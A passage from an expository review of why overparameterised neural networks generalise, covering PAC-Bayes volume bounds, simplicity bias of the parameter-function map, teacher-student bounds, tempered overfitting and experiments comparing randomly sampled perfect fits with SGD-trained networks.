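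An exact guarantee would need proof that the sampler is close to the Gibbs posterior. For Maurer and colleagues' smallest network, with 392,500 weights, known theorems would require steps of about $10^{-7}$ even under favourable assumptions, which is too small to be practical. They instead calibrate the area. They train the same network on random labels, where the true error must be 1/2, and find the factor that scales the measured area so that the bound equals 1/2. They then multiply the area for the true labels by this factor, which is 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10.

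The calibration assumes that sampling errors distort both areas in the same proportion. The only argument given for this is a sketch in a simple linear model. The calibrated bounds were above the test error in every case tested, often only slightly, but they are not guarantees. Because both calibration factors are below 1, the bounds are also tighter than the measured areas would make them.

On the full ten-class MNIST task, they compare their results with networks that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had trained to minimise PAC-Bayes bounds.

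| Network and method | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Maurer and colleagues | 3.4% | 24.7% |
| Fully connected, minimised bound (lowest bound) | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| Fully connected, minimised bound (lowest test error) | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| Convolutional, Maurer and colleagues | 1.8% | 20.3% |
| Convolutional, minimised bound (lowest bound) | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Convolutional, minimised bound (lowest test error) | 1.5% | 36.5% |

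Cooling gives a smaller bound than the earlier methods without a special training objective, but only the earlier bounds are rigorous. Even the calibrated figures are seven to eleven times the test error.

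## Why would a large network give the target a large volume?

The PAC-Bayes bounds imply a low error when the volume is large, but they do not explain why it would be large. The bounds are useful only if $\ln(1/V(S))$ is much smaller than $n$, which is the case if the flawless mass $\tilde p$ is not too small. The size of $\tilde p$ depends on how a prior over weights distributes probability over functions.

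### Many weight settings for one function

The *parameter-function map* sends each setting of a network's weights to the classifier the network computes with those weights. A uniform prior over settings can give a very uneven prior over functions, as in the two-parameter model $pqx$.

Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with classifiers written as strings of $C$ bits. The computer reads a string up to the first "END" marker and ignores the rest. If a rule takes 20 bits to write, including the marker, any string that begins with those 20 bits computes it. A random string therefore computes the rule with probability at least $2^{-20}$, whether $C$ is a hundred or a million. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 169 examples are enough to learn the rule by guess and check, the same number as for a class with $2^{20}$ members.

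Suppose we choose uniformly among valid descriptions only, with no ignored bits. The rules are the same, but those with short descriptions are no longer more likely to be chosen, and the number of examples in the bound grows with $C$. The first encoding favoured these rules because its redundancy is greatest for short descriptions.

### What random networks compute

For a small enough network, we can draw random weights and count how often each function appears. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* does this for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, and the network can compute nearly all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly all give different functions.

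The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to $1/(r\ln 2^{128})$, which has no fitted parameters and is about 1.1% for the most common function. If the formula holds for all $2^{128}$ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws are only enough to test it over the top ten or so orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, meaning that the string of each function's 128 outputs compressed well.

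The theory offered for this pattern gives an upper limit on the probability of a function $f$, $P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network. This limit implies that complex functions are rare, but not that every simple function is common. A volume bound on the generalisation error needs a lower limit on the target's probability, which this theory does not provide.

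A preference for simple functions also has to be strong enough to outweigh the greater number of complex ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so if each has probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, their total probability is roughly proportional to $2^{(1-a)K}$. If $a = 1$, every level of complexity gets the same share of the prior. If $a$ is between 0 and 1, complex functions get nearly all of it, even though each simple function is more likely than each complex one.

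In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the standard deviation of the random weights in ten-layer tanh networks with seven inputs. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior was spread almost evenly across levels of complexity. At 8, the network was in a chaotic regime and most of the prior lay on complex functions. Even then, they estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

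They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the network with the larger weights did much worse. On very complex targets, both did poorly. The result supports the idea that the prior matters, but only indirectly, because the networks were trained by a form of gradient descent. The size of the random weights also sets where training starts, so it could affect the outcome in other ways.

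### A narrow teacher inside a wide student

Buzaglo and colleagues prove the missing lower limit for networks whose parameters each take one of $Q$ values, including zero. The network, called the student, has $d_0$ inputs and layers of $d_1, \dots, d_L$ units, with a single output unit ($d_L = 1$). The prior is uniform over all parameter settings. The teacher network has the same depth and allowed values but narrower layers of $d_1^*, \dots, d_L^*$ units.

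In each layer $l$ of the student, choose $d_l^*$ units to act as copies of the teacher's units and call the others spares. The student computes the teacher's function if

- every weight from an input or a copy to a copy equals the teacher's weight,
- every copy has the teacher's bias, and
- every weight from a spare to a copy is zero.

The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, the copies have the same inputs, weights and biases as the teacher's units, so they produce the same values. If the copies in one layer match the teacher's units, the copies in the next layer receive the teacher's values and nothing from the spares, so they match too. The output unit is a copy, so the student's output equals the teacher's.

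The incoming weights and biases of the spares can take any values. Each copy in layer $l$ has $d_{l-1}$ incoming weights and one bias, all fixed, so the number of fixed parameters is

$$M = \sum_{l=1}^{L} d_l^*\,(d_{l-1}+1).$$

Each takes its required value with probability $1/Q$. Hence

$$\tilde p \ge Q^{-M}, \qquad \ln\frac{1}{\tilde p} \le M\ln Q .$$

The guess-and-check bound then gives $(M\ln Q + 3\ln(2/\delta))/\varepsilon$ as a sufficient number of examples.

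In this example, the teacher and student each have 20 inputs, one hidden layer and four weight levels. The teacher has 5 hidden units and the student has 1,000. The five hidden copies have $5\times 21 = 105$ fixed parameters and the output unit has 1,001, so $M = 1{,}106$. The table compares this with the finite-class bound for all students and for networks of the teacher's size, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

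| Networks counted | Parameters that matter | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 22,001 | 305,029 |
| Students that copy the teacher | 1,106 | 15,443 |
| Networks of the teacher's size | 111 | 1,569 |

The student can therefore have more parameters than training examples and still have a guarantee on its generalisation error. It needs about ten times as many examples as a learner that knew the teacher's size, because 995 of the 1,106 fixed parameters are zeros that switch off the spare hidden units. Each further hidden unit adds one such zero, which raises the number of examples needed by 14. If the bound instead counts all students, each further unit adds 22 parameters and raises the number needed by 305.

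A target with a "large" volume may still be far too rare to find by guessing. Here the lower limit on $\tilde p$ is about $10^{-666}$. That is large only compared with the average volume for 15,443 random labels, which is about $10^{-4649}$.

The true volume is larger than this lower bound, partly because the copies can sit anywhere in the hidden layer. If the teacher's hidden units are all different and all affect its output, there are about $10^{15}$ non-overlapping ways to place them, but counting them all reduces the number of examples required by only 345. Spare units can also cancel each other out or be too weak to change the sign of the output. Nobody has counted these cases, so the bound may be very loose.

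With more layers, silencing the spare units requires fixing more parameters, because each spare connects to every copy in the next layer. If the student has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and the teacher has two of 50, copying the teacher fixes 52,101 of the student's roughly one million parameters. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this number by multiplying each unit's input by an adjustable scale, as some common architectures do. Setting a unit's scale and bias to zero switches it off, provided the activation function is zero at zero. The number of fixed parameters is then $\sum_l (d_l^* d_{l-1}^* + 2d_l)$, or 7,552 in this example. The researchers also prove similar results for convolutional networks, with channels in place of units.

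### How small would the teacher have to be?

Nobody knows the teacher for real data, so Buzaglo and colleagues ask how small it would have to be for their bound to match real networks' error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They assume that weights are stored in two bits, which lowers these networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and that the teacher is smaller than the network by the same proportion in every layer.

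For ResNet18, with an error of 30%, the teacher could have an eighth of the student's channels and about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50, with an error of 25%, it could have a twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 parameters. Networks of this size can compute complicated functions, so the requirement is not absurd.

But the theorem assumes a teacher that makes no mistakes, so the calculation supposes that a network with an eighth of ResNet18's channels could label every ImageNet photograph correctly. The full ResNet18 gets 30% of them wrong after training. Buzaglo and colleagues reply that such a teacher might exist but be very hard to find by training, since small networks are harder to optimise. They acknowledge that they cannot check this. The theorem also covers only two classes, while ImageNet has a thousand.

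### Continuous weights and margins

With continuous weights, an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero, so the bound has to use $V(S)$ instead of $\tilde p$. As with the cap around a linear classifier, $V(S)$ depends on how far the weights can move before some training label changes.

Buzaglo and colleagues answer it for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and the "leaky ReLU" activation, which multiplies negative values by a constant and leaves positive ones alone. Each hidden unit of the teacher divides the input space with a hyperplane. They assume that, with high probability, every training input lies at an angle of more than $\alpha$ from all of these hyperplanes, and that the teacher's output has a similar margin $\beta$, larger than $\alpha$. The main terms of the resulting limit on $\ln(1/V(S))$ are

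$$d_1^*\,d_0\ln\frac{1}{\sin\alpha} + d_1\ln\frac{1}{\sin\gamma}, \qquad \cos\gamma = \frac{\cos\beta}{\cos\alpha}.$$

The margin thus has the same role as the number of weight levels. With $\alpha = 1°$, each incoming weight of a copied unit contributes 4.0 nats, compared with 1.4 nats for four levels. The second term again grows in proportion to the student's width.

The condition is hard to meet, because one training input close to one hyperplane makes $\alpha$ tiny. For Gaussian inputs, Buzaglo and colleagues found margins close to the limit of numerical precision, so the result is no better than the one for quantised weights.

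### Random formulas

For Boolean formulas, the size of the student need not matter at all. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, considers formulas drawn as random trees. Each internal node is AND or OR with equal probability, and each leaf is a random variable or its negation. Let $N$ be the number of variables and $L_f$ the number of gates in the smallest tree that computes a function $f$. By an earlier theorem, a large random tree computes $f$ with probability at least

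$$\frac14\left(\frac{1}{8N}\right)^{L_f}.$$

The size of the random tree does not appear. There are $2^{2^N}$ Boolean functions of $N$ variables, so a uniform choice among them would give each one, even the simplest, a probability of only $2^{-2^N}$.

Berchenko's learning algorithm is guess and check, and Berchenko proves that it generalises by counting guesses, much as Buzaglo and colleagues do. We can also put the probability above into the mean-ratio bound. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, each gate in the target adds $\ln(8\times784) = 8.7$ nats to the negative log-probability, which adds 87 examples to the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A million images are therefore enough for any target with up to about 11,400 gates.

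Berchenko estimates the permitted size to be on the order of 350,000 gates for the same number of images. The calculation uses base-10 logarithms where the derivation needs natural ones, leaves out the constants, and requires only that the result be better than chance.

These trees are very different from neural networks, and Berchenko expects wide and deep networks to favour simple functions for different reasons. The outputs of a very wide random network are approximately jointly Gaussian, and Berchenko describes these random functions as simple and well-behaved. In a deep, narrow network, the layers can gradually erase the differences between inputs. Berchenko shows that if the random weights are small enough, inputs near zero shrink towards zero as they pass through the layers, and the output becomes almost constant. A constant function is as simple as possible, but a prior concentrated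 on it leaves almost no volume for any other target.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

The narrow-teacher bound gets weaker as the student gets wider. With 15,443 examples and 100,000 hidden units, it guarantees nothing. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check fails as width increases in a simpler model, so the problem may not be only a weakness of the bound's proof.

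In this model, the target is a low-rank matrix $W^*$. Each training example consists of a measurement matrix $A$ and the number $\langle A, W^*\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The learner's guess is a product of $d$ weight matrices, $W = W_d\cdots W_1$, possibly with an activation function between them. The inner dimension $k$ is the width and $d$ is the depth. Because the labels are real numbers, a guess counts as fitting the data if its mean squared training error is below a fixed threshold. The test error is measured on matrices orthogonal to all the training ones.

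The first theorem covers activations that satisfy $\sigma(-x) = -\sigma(x)$, including tanh and no activation at all. As the width grows, the probability that guess and check achieves a low test error approaches the probability for a single random draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference is of order $1/\sqrt k$. The probabilities converge because the entries of $W$ become independent Gaussians, so the training measurements carry no information about the orthogonal measurements. Similarly, under a uniform prior over all functions, training labels carry no information about unseen inputs.

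An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent with small initial weights does approximately recover $W^*$ when the depth is two, there is no activation function and the measurements are suitable. According to Alexander and colleagues, this is the first case in which guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

Wide networks need not fail in the same way on images. Each column of $W$ is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and any two such inputs are orthogonal. A wide random network with one of these activations gives independent outputs for orthogonal inputs, but similar outputs for similar inputs. A labelled photograph can therefore still provide information about the labels of similar photographs.

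Depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem assumes that $W^*$ has rank one and norm one, that the network has no activation function, and that the prior is Gaussian but rescaled so that the product always has norm one. The probability that a random fit's test error exceeds a constant multiple of the training threshold is then of order $1/d$.

This works because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others, which makes it nearly a rank-one matrix. The theorem also assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices: for every matrix $D$ of rank at most two, the sum of the squared measurements is at least $(1-\kappa)\|D\|^2$, for some $\kappa$ below 1. If $W$ has rank exactly one, then $W-W^*$ has rank at most two. A mean squared training error below $\tau$ therefore implies

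$$\|W-W^*\|^2 < \frac{n\tau}{1-\kappa}.$$

The full proof allows for $W$ being only close to rank one.

Alexander and colleagues tested both effects on rank-one 5×5 matrices, with 15 measurements. At depth two, guess and check got worse with width until it was no better than ignoring the data, while gradient descent did well at every width for the activations the theorem covers. At width five, increasing the depth to ten brought guess and check closer to gradient descent.

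The first theorem keeps the training threshold fixed as the width grows, so it leaves open whether guess and check would succeed with a stricter threshold. The second theorem holds because the target has rank one and the prior happens to concentrate near rank-one matrices. It doesn't cover targets of higher rank, to which such a prior would presumably give very little volume.

### Fitting wrong labels

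Every result so far in favour of a large volume assumes that the labels follow a simple rule. Suppose instead that each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon^*$, independently of everything else. The teacher then has true error $\varepsilon^*$, no hypothesis has zero true error, and a perfect fit must reproduce the flipped labels too.

This puts a limit on the volume that no choice of network or prior can avoid. For a fixed set of distinct inputs, each hypothesis produces exactly one labelling, so the volumes for all $2^n$ labellings add up to 1. They therefore form a probability distribution over labellings. When the labels are drawn from some other distribution, the average of $\log_2(1/V(S))$ is at least the entropy of that distribution, which here is $nH(\varepsilon^*)$ bits, with

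$$H(\varepsilon^*) = -\varepsilon^*\log_2\varepsilon^* - (1-\varepsilon^*)\log_2(1-\varepsilon^*).$$

So $\ln(1/V(S))/n$ does not tend to zero as $n$ grows. With 10% of labels flipped, it is at least 0.469 bits per example on average. At 0.469 bits per example, the PAC-Bayes bound on the average error approaches 27.8% from above.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that some large networks come close to this limit. Their weights are 0 or 1, their units output 0 or 1, and each unit has a scale that can switch the unit off. One part of the network copies the teacher, and another outputs 1 on the training inputs with flipped labels and 0 on the other training inputs. Two final layers reverse the teacher's output wherever the second part outputs 1. The second part needs only about $nH(\varepsilon^*)$ weights, plus terms that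 grow more slowly with $n$, so the volume is not much smaller than $2^{-nH(\varepsilon^*)}$.

This gives the expected error of a random perfect fit, measured against noisy labels. If the label flips are independent of the input, the error approaches $2\varepsilon^*(1-\varepsilon^*)$. If the noise can depend on the input, the proven upper bound on the error approaches $1-2^{-H(\varepsilon^*)}$.

| Labels flipped (the teacher's error) | Random perfect fit, independent noise | Upper limit, any noise |
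|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |

We would see an error of $2\varepsilon^*(1-\varepsilon^*)$ if the fitted network disagreed with the teacher at random on a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of new inputs. With 10% noise, the network disagrees with the teacher on about 10% of new inputs, even though the teacher's answers there are correct. Harel and colleagues call this *tempered* overfitting, because the network does worse than the teacher but much better than chance.

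A rough calculation suggests why the network reverses labels on new inputs at about the rate they were flipped in the training data. Suppose the part of the network that memorises the flips behaves like a random pattern that reverses each input's label with probability $q$. If $k$ of the $n$ training labels are flipped, the pattern matches them all with probability $q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$, which is largest at $q = k/n$. Patterns with the same flip rate as the training data are therefore the most likely to fit. A pattern that reversed labels only on the $k$ flipped training inputs would cause fewer errors on new inputs, but it would take many more bits to specify because it would have to distinguish those inputs from all other possible ones.

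Choosing the smallest network that fits the data, instead of a random one that fits, does not help. Harel and colleagues prove that, for independent noise, the smallest network's expected error approaches the same value as the random network's.

The theorem applies to networks with at least 16 layers, whose widths exceed the teacher's by more than about $n^{3/4}$ units. For 50,000 examples, that is over 3,300 units per layer before logarithmic factors. The total number of units must be well below $n$, though the number of weights can be far above it. Repeated inputs must be rare, because a network cannot fit two copies of an input with different labels. The limit for arbitrary noise gets weaker with more weight levels. At 10% noise, it rises from 27.8% with two levels to 47.8% with four, because each weight used for memorising then takes two bits instead of one.

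## Do randomly chosen perfect fits generalise as well as trained networks?

The volume bounds describe a perfect fit drawn at random from the prior, but people train networks by gradient descent, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each correction to the weights from a small batch of examples. The *volume hypothesis*, which offers a link between the two, is that most of the volume of weight settings with zero training error belongs to settings that generalise well. In the notation of the bounds, the bad share $V_\varepsilon(S)/V(S)$ is small for some usefully small $\varepsilon$. Pakman and colleagues use this definition and credit the idea to Chiang et al.

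Supporters often also claim that networks generalise because of their architecture and that the training method is secondary. Testing this requires comparing random fits directly with trained networks, because the claim could be false even if only a small share of perfect fits generalise badly. For example, if random fits average 83% accuracy on a two-class task and trained networks average 96%, random fits do much better than chance, but trained networks still make about three quarters fewer errors.

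### The width of a basin

Some researchers use "volume hypothesis" to mean that gradient descent tends to end in wide, flat *basins* because they take up more space, and that flat basins generalise well. A basin is a connected region of weight space where the training loss (the smooth measure of error that gradient descent reduces) stays low. Pakman and colleagues distinguish their own definition from this one, which they attribute to Fan and colleagues and to Scherlis and Belrose's *Estimating the probability of sampling a trained neural network at random* (2025).

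Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volume of the basins around trained networks. They moved away from the trained weights in a random direction until the training loss exceeded 0.1, recorded the distance $r$, and repeated this for 500 directions. With $N$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$, so small differences in $r$ become large differences in volume. In a network with 100,000 weights, a basin 1% wider in every direction has about $10^{432}$ times the volume.

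Fan and colleagues trained some networks on 60 MNIST images and others on all 60,000, then measured the size of each network's basin using the loss on the 60 images alone. The networks trained on 60 images had larger basins, but their test accuracy was about 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the others. Much more accurate classifiers that fit the 60 images therefore exist, but training on those images alone does not find them. Fan and colleagues suggest that training misses these classifiers because their basins are so small.

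This result contradicts the idea that flatter basins always generalise better. It is weaker evidence about the volume hypothesis as defined above, because a random draw depends on the total volumes of good and bad fits. As Fan and colleagues point out, many small basins can together have more volume than a few large ones.

### Sampling linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, researchers can sample the version space without guessing. Each training example restricts the weights to one side of a hyperplane, and Theisen and colleagues used a random walk that always satisfies these restrictions. Besides the handwritten zeros and ones, they separated shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. With 350 examples, about 60% of the random fits to the clothing pictures reached 95% test accuracy, and nearly all reached 92%. For the digits, nearly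 all reached 95%.

These classifiers have 784 weights, so they can fit any labelling of 350 linearly independent images. Random fits can therefore generalise well even when the model class can memorise the training set.

Theisen and colleagues also sampled networks with one hidden layer, in which the hidden units keep fixed random weights and only the output weights vary. As they increased the number of hidden units and examples in proportion, the errors of the random fits clustered more tightly around a typical value. They conjecture that this happens quite generally, and prove a related result for a simple model. In that model, we reverse the sign of every input labelled −1, and every pair of inputs then has the same correlation $\rho$. For large $n$, the error of a random perfect fit approximately follows a gamma distribution with mean

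$$\frac{1-\rho}{\rho\,n}.$$

The annealed formula gives the same distribution when the exponent $\alpha$ of the density near zero error is $(1-\rho)/\rho$.

These experiments support the volume hypothesis for linear and random-feature classifiers. However, they compare random fits with deliberately bad ones, so they do not show whether ordinary training does better than choosing a perfect fit at random.

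### SGD as a random draw

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, directly compared randomly chosen perfect fits with trained networks on the task of separating even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once the network fitted all the training images. After each run they recorded the network's labels on 100 test images. They then counted how often each labelling appeared, out of the $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible.

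Guess and check is infeasible for 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues simulated random fits using the Gaussian approximation for very wide networks. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the simulated random fits. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of both distributions. They conclude that the architecture is the main reason these networks generalise, and that SGD has a smaller effect that depends on its settings.

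The agreement is less remarkable than the figure of $10^{30}$ suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that each test image has its own probability of being misclassified, and that these errors are roughly independent. The probability of any labelling is then a product of 100 numbers, one per image, most close to 0 or 1. The two distributions match if SGD and the random fits misclassify each image about equally often.

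Mingard and colleagues' simulated fits also differ from those of the Gibbs learner. Their calculation sets target values of +1 and −1 for the labels and favours networks whose outputs are close to these targets on every training image, whereas a perfect fit only needs outputs with the correct sign. They also ran tests that required only correct signs, using a cruder approximation. The probabilities were still strongly correlated, though they matched less closely.

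On a much smaller dataset of radar measurements, with 301 training examples, the order was reversed. Adam, a common variant of SGD, had an average error of 4.59%, and the simulated random fits had 5.41%. The test set had only 50 examples, so this result is weak evidence that the amount of data matters.

### Guess and check with a few images

Chiang et al. avoided the wide-network approximation by using guess and check, which limits the size of the training set. A network that labelled images by coin toss would fit 16 images about once in 65,536 guesses and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion. On very small training sets, they found that random fits had about the same test accuracy as SGD-trained networks with similar losses. They also reported test accuracy comparable to SGD for networks trained with several other gradient-free methods.

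Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced Chiang et al.'s finding that random fits generalise about as well as SGD to how Chiang et al. had initialised SGD. They collected 2,000 perfect fits to 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens from each method, using LeNet, a small convolutional network. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang et al. had done, the average test accuracy was 82.8% for random fits and 83.6% for SGD. When they scaled the initial weights to the size of each layer, which is standard practice, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of the random fits hardly changed.

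The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guess and check. The network's activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant multiplies the outputs by the same constant and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Guess and check uses only these labels, whereas SGD follows the gradient of the loss. Large weights make the outputs so large that the loss is almost zero as soon as every label is correct. The gradient is then tiny, and training effectively stops. With smaller weights, SGD continues to move the decision boundary away from the training examples after it has fitted them.

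To check that this was a real bias of SGD, Peleg and Hein started SGD from 500 random perfect fits, which had an average test accuracy of 82.5%. Further training raised the average to about 95%.

Peleg and Hein also criticise how Chiang et al. compared networks with similar losses. Scaling up the weights of a perfect fit lowers its loss without changing its predictions, so Chiang et al. divided the outputs by the product of the layers' weight norms before comparing losses. Peleg and Hein argue that this product is poorly suited to comparing networks of different widths. They instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, which relates the loss more closely to the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. At a fixed normalised loss, the accuracy of random fits rose with width under the original method and fell with width under the new one.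 The average accuracy over all random fits, which needs no normalisation, stayed about the same across widths.

Most of these experiments used 32 training images or fewer. Peleg and Hein also ran guess and check with 128 images of zeros and sevens, and again found that widening the network improved SGD but not the random fits. Guess and check could not have worked with 128 images unless the volume was large. If the labels were coin tosses, a fit would take about $10^{38}$ guesses. Even if each fit took a trillion guesses, the volume would be $10^{-12}$, and the PAC-Bayes bound on the average error would be about 21% at $\delta = 0.05$. So on an easy task, the volume can be large enough for a useful guarantee even though SGD finds better classifiers than a random draw.

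### How the Wang–Landau method works

Guess and check is hopeless for ten classes, because fitting 30 images by random guessing would take about $10^{30}$ attempts. Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a system that have a very rare energy. Wang and Landau published a method for this in 2001, and Pakman and colleagues apply it to networks in which each weight is +1 or −1.

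Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of weight settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. We want to know how $g$ varies with $Q$ when $A$ is at its maximum, because this gives the distribution of test accuracy over the version space. The method estimates $g$ during a random walk through the weight settings. It starts with $g = 1$ for every pair $(A,Q)$ and a factor $f = e$, and repeats these steps:

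1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies $(A',Q')$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\; g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$. Otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current pair by $f$, and add one to that pair's count of visits.
4. Once all pairs have had a similar number of visits, reset the counts and replace $f$ by $\sqrt f$.

The acceptance rule compensates for differences in volume. Suppose 1,000 settings have one pair of accuracies, a single setting has another, and each proposal picks any of the 1,001 settings at random. An ordinary random walk would spend 99.9% of its time in the larger group. If the estimates are correct, the walk always accepts a move into the smaller group and accepts a move out of it with probability 1/1,000. The walk then spends half its time in each group, because moves in the two directions balance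 at that split.

If the estimate for a pair is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and step 3 raises the estimate. Large values of $f$ correct the estimates quickly but crudely, and smaller ones refine them. Pakman and colleagues stop when $\ln f$ reaches $2^{-17}$, after taking the square root of $f$ 17 times.

The method needs far fewer steps than listing every setting, but it is still slow. Pakman and colleagues' smallest network has 75,958 weights, and every step requires computing the network's accuracy on all the training images and 10,000 test images. They therefore restricted the walk to settings that made at most five training mistakes and whose test accuracy fell within a range ten percentage points wide. Several walks covered overlapping parts of this range and occasionally exchanged weight settings. The longest run took 645 hours.

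Because of this restriction, the method gives only the relative volumes of different test accuracies within the range, not the total volume $V(S)$. It can therefore show how well a typical perfect fit generalises, but it does not provide the $V(S)$ needed for a PAC-Bayes bound.

### Random fits in binary networks

Pakman and colleagues used 30, 300 and 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their base network has one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. One variant adds a convolutional layer, and another has twice as many hidden units. They trained the same networks with SGD and with gradient descent on the full training set, using a method designed for binary weights. The table shows the base network's test accuracy on MNIST. For random fits, it gives the accuracy with the largest volume, and almost all of the volume lies close to it.

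| Training images | Random fits | SGD | Full gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

With 30 images, random fits are much more accurate than chance (10%), but SGD is almost twice as accurate as random fits. With 600 images, SGD's lead falls to 6.7 percentage points. The next table gives this lead for all six combinations of network and dataset.

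| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The lead shrinks a great deal between 30 and 300 images in all six cases. Between 300 and 600 images, it grows in three of them, by at most 1.1 points. These increases may be noise, because the reported spread of SGD's accuracy in those three cases is between 2.5 and 6.6 points.

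Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. But a shrinking lead in percentage points is not enough to show this, because all the errors are shrinking too. In the planar example, a random perfect fit has a mean error of $2/(3(n+1))$, and the midpoint of the version space has a mean error of $1/(2(n+1))$. The difference tends to zero as $n$ grows, but the random fit's mean error is always a third larger.

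In relative terms, the advantage of gradient descent over random fits grows with more data on MNIST but shrinks on Fashion-MNIST. For the base network on MNIST, random fits make 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST it falls for all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network.

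With 600 MNIST images, full gradient descent beats SGD by 1.7 to 6.8 points, so the SGD results understate how well gradient training can do with these networks. Peleg and Hein had criticised the earlier experiments for a similar reason.

Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from those normally used. The largest has about 152,000 weights, and 600 images are 1% of MNIST's training set. Binary weights also have a fixed size, so training cannot scale them as it does continuous weights.

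### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found that typical networks can generalise better than trained ones. They used a version of the Wang–Landau method for continuous weights, which moves the weights as a molecular simulation moves particles. In the published paper (2026), they report that the networks with the largest volume at low training loss generally did better than SGD-trained networks across four tasks, and that the advantage was larger in narrower networks.

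Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict with Peleg and Hein to the amount of data. They describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as using large samples, and place their own between those and Peleg and Hein's. In their experiments, SGD's lead fell as the number of images rose from 30 to 300. But SGD still led by 6.7 to 11.7 points with 600 images, so the experiments do not reach a size at which random fits catch up, and the amount of data may not be the whole explanation.

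Another possible reason is that the experiments sample different sets of networks. Peleg and Hein and Pakman and colleagues accept any network with zero training error. Yang and colleagues require a low training loss, which can exclude networks that classify some training examples correctly by only a small margin. Mingard and colleagues' main calculation also favours outputs close to the target values. Since Peleg and Hein found that SGD tends to find networks with wide margins, these stricter conditions may select some of the same networks as SGD. Sampling networks with the same architecture and training data under both the zero-error and low-loss conditions would test this explanation.

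### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein varied LeNet's width so that the number of parameters ranged from 269 to 43,746. Networks trained with SGD improved steadily with width and had wider margins. The accuracy of random fits stayed about the same, as did the probability that a random network fitted the training data. The narrow-teacher theorem's lower limit on the volume falls with width, so the measurements suggest that the limit is loose for wide networks.

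The other studies found different effects of width. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check gets worse as width increases in matrix factorisation. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, doubling the hidden layer made random fits slightly more accurate in five of six comparisons. None of these studies found that random fits improve with width as much as SGD does in Peleg and Hein's experiments, so random choice does not explain why wider networks generalise better in those experiments.

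Adding layers made random fits less accurate in Peleg and Hein's tests, while SGD's accuracy either fell or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data. Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture, since it affected both methods, but they do not expect it to hold for large training sets. By contrast, Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that on a simple task with points arranged in spirals, the perfect fits with the largest volume had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. In Pakman and colleagues' tests on MNIST, an extra layer raised the accuracy of random fits from 66.6% to 70.5% with 300 images, but lowered it from 75.0% to 72.9% with 600. The effect of depth seems to depend on whether the functions that deep random networks tend to compute suit the task.

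### Networks that generalise late

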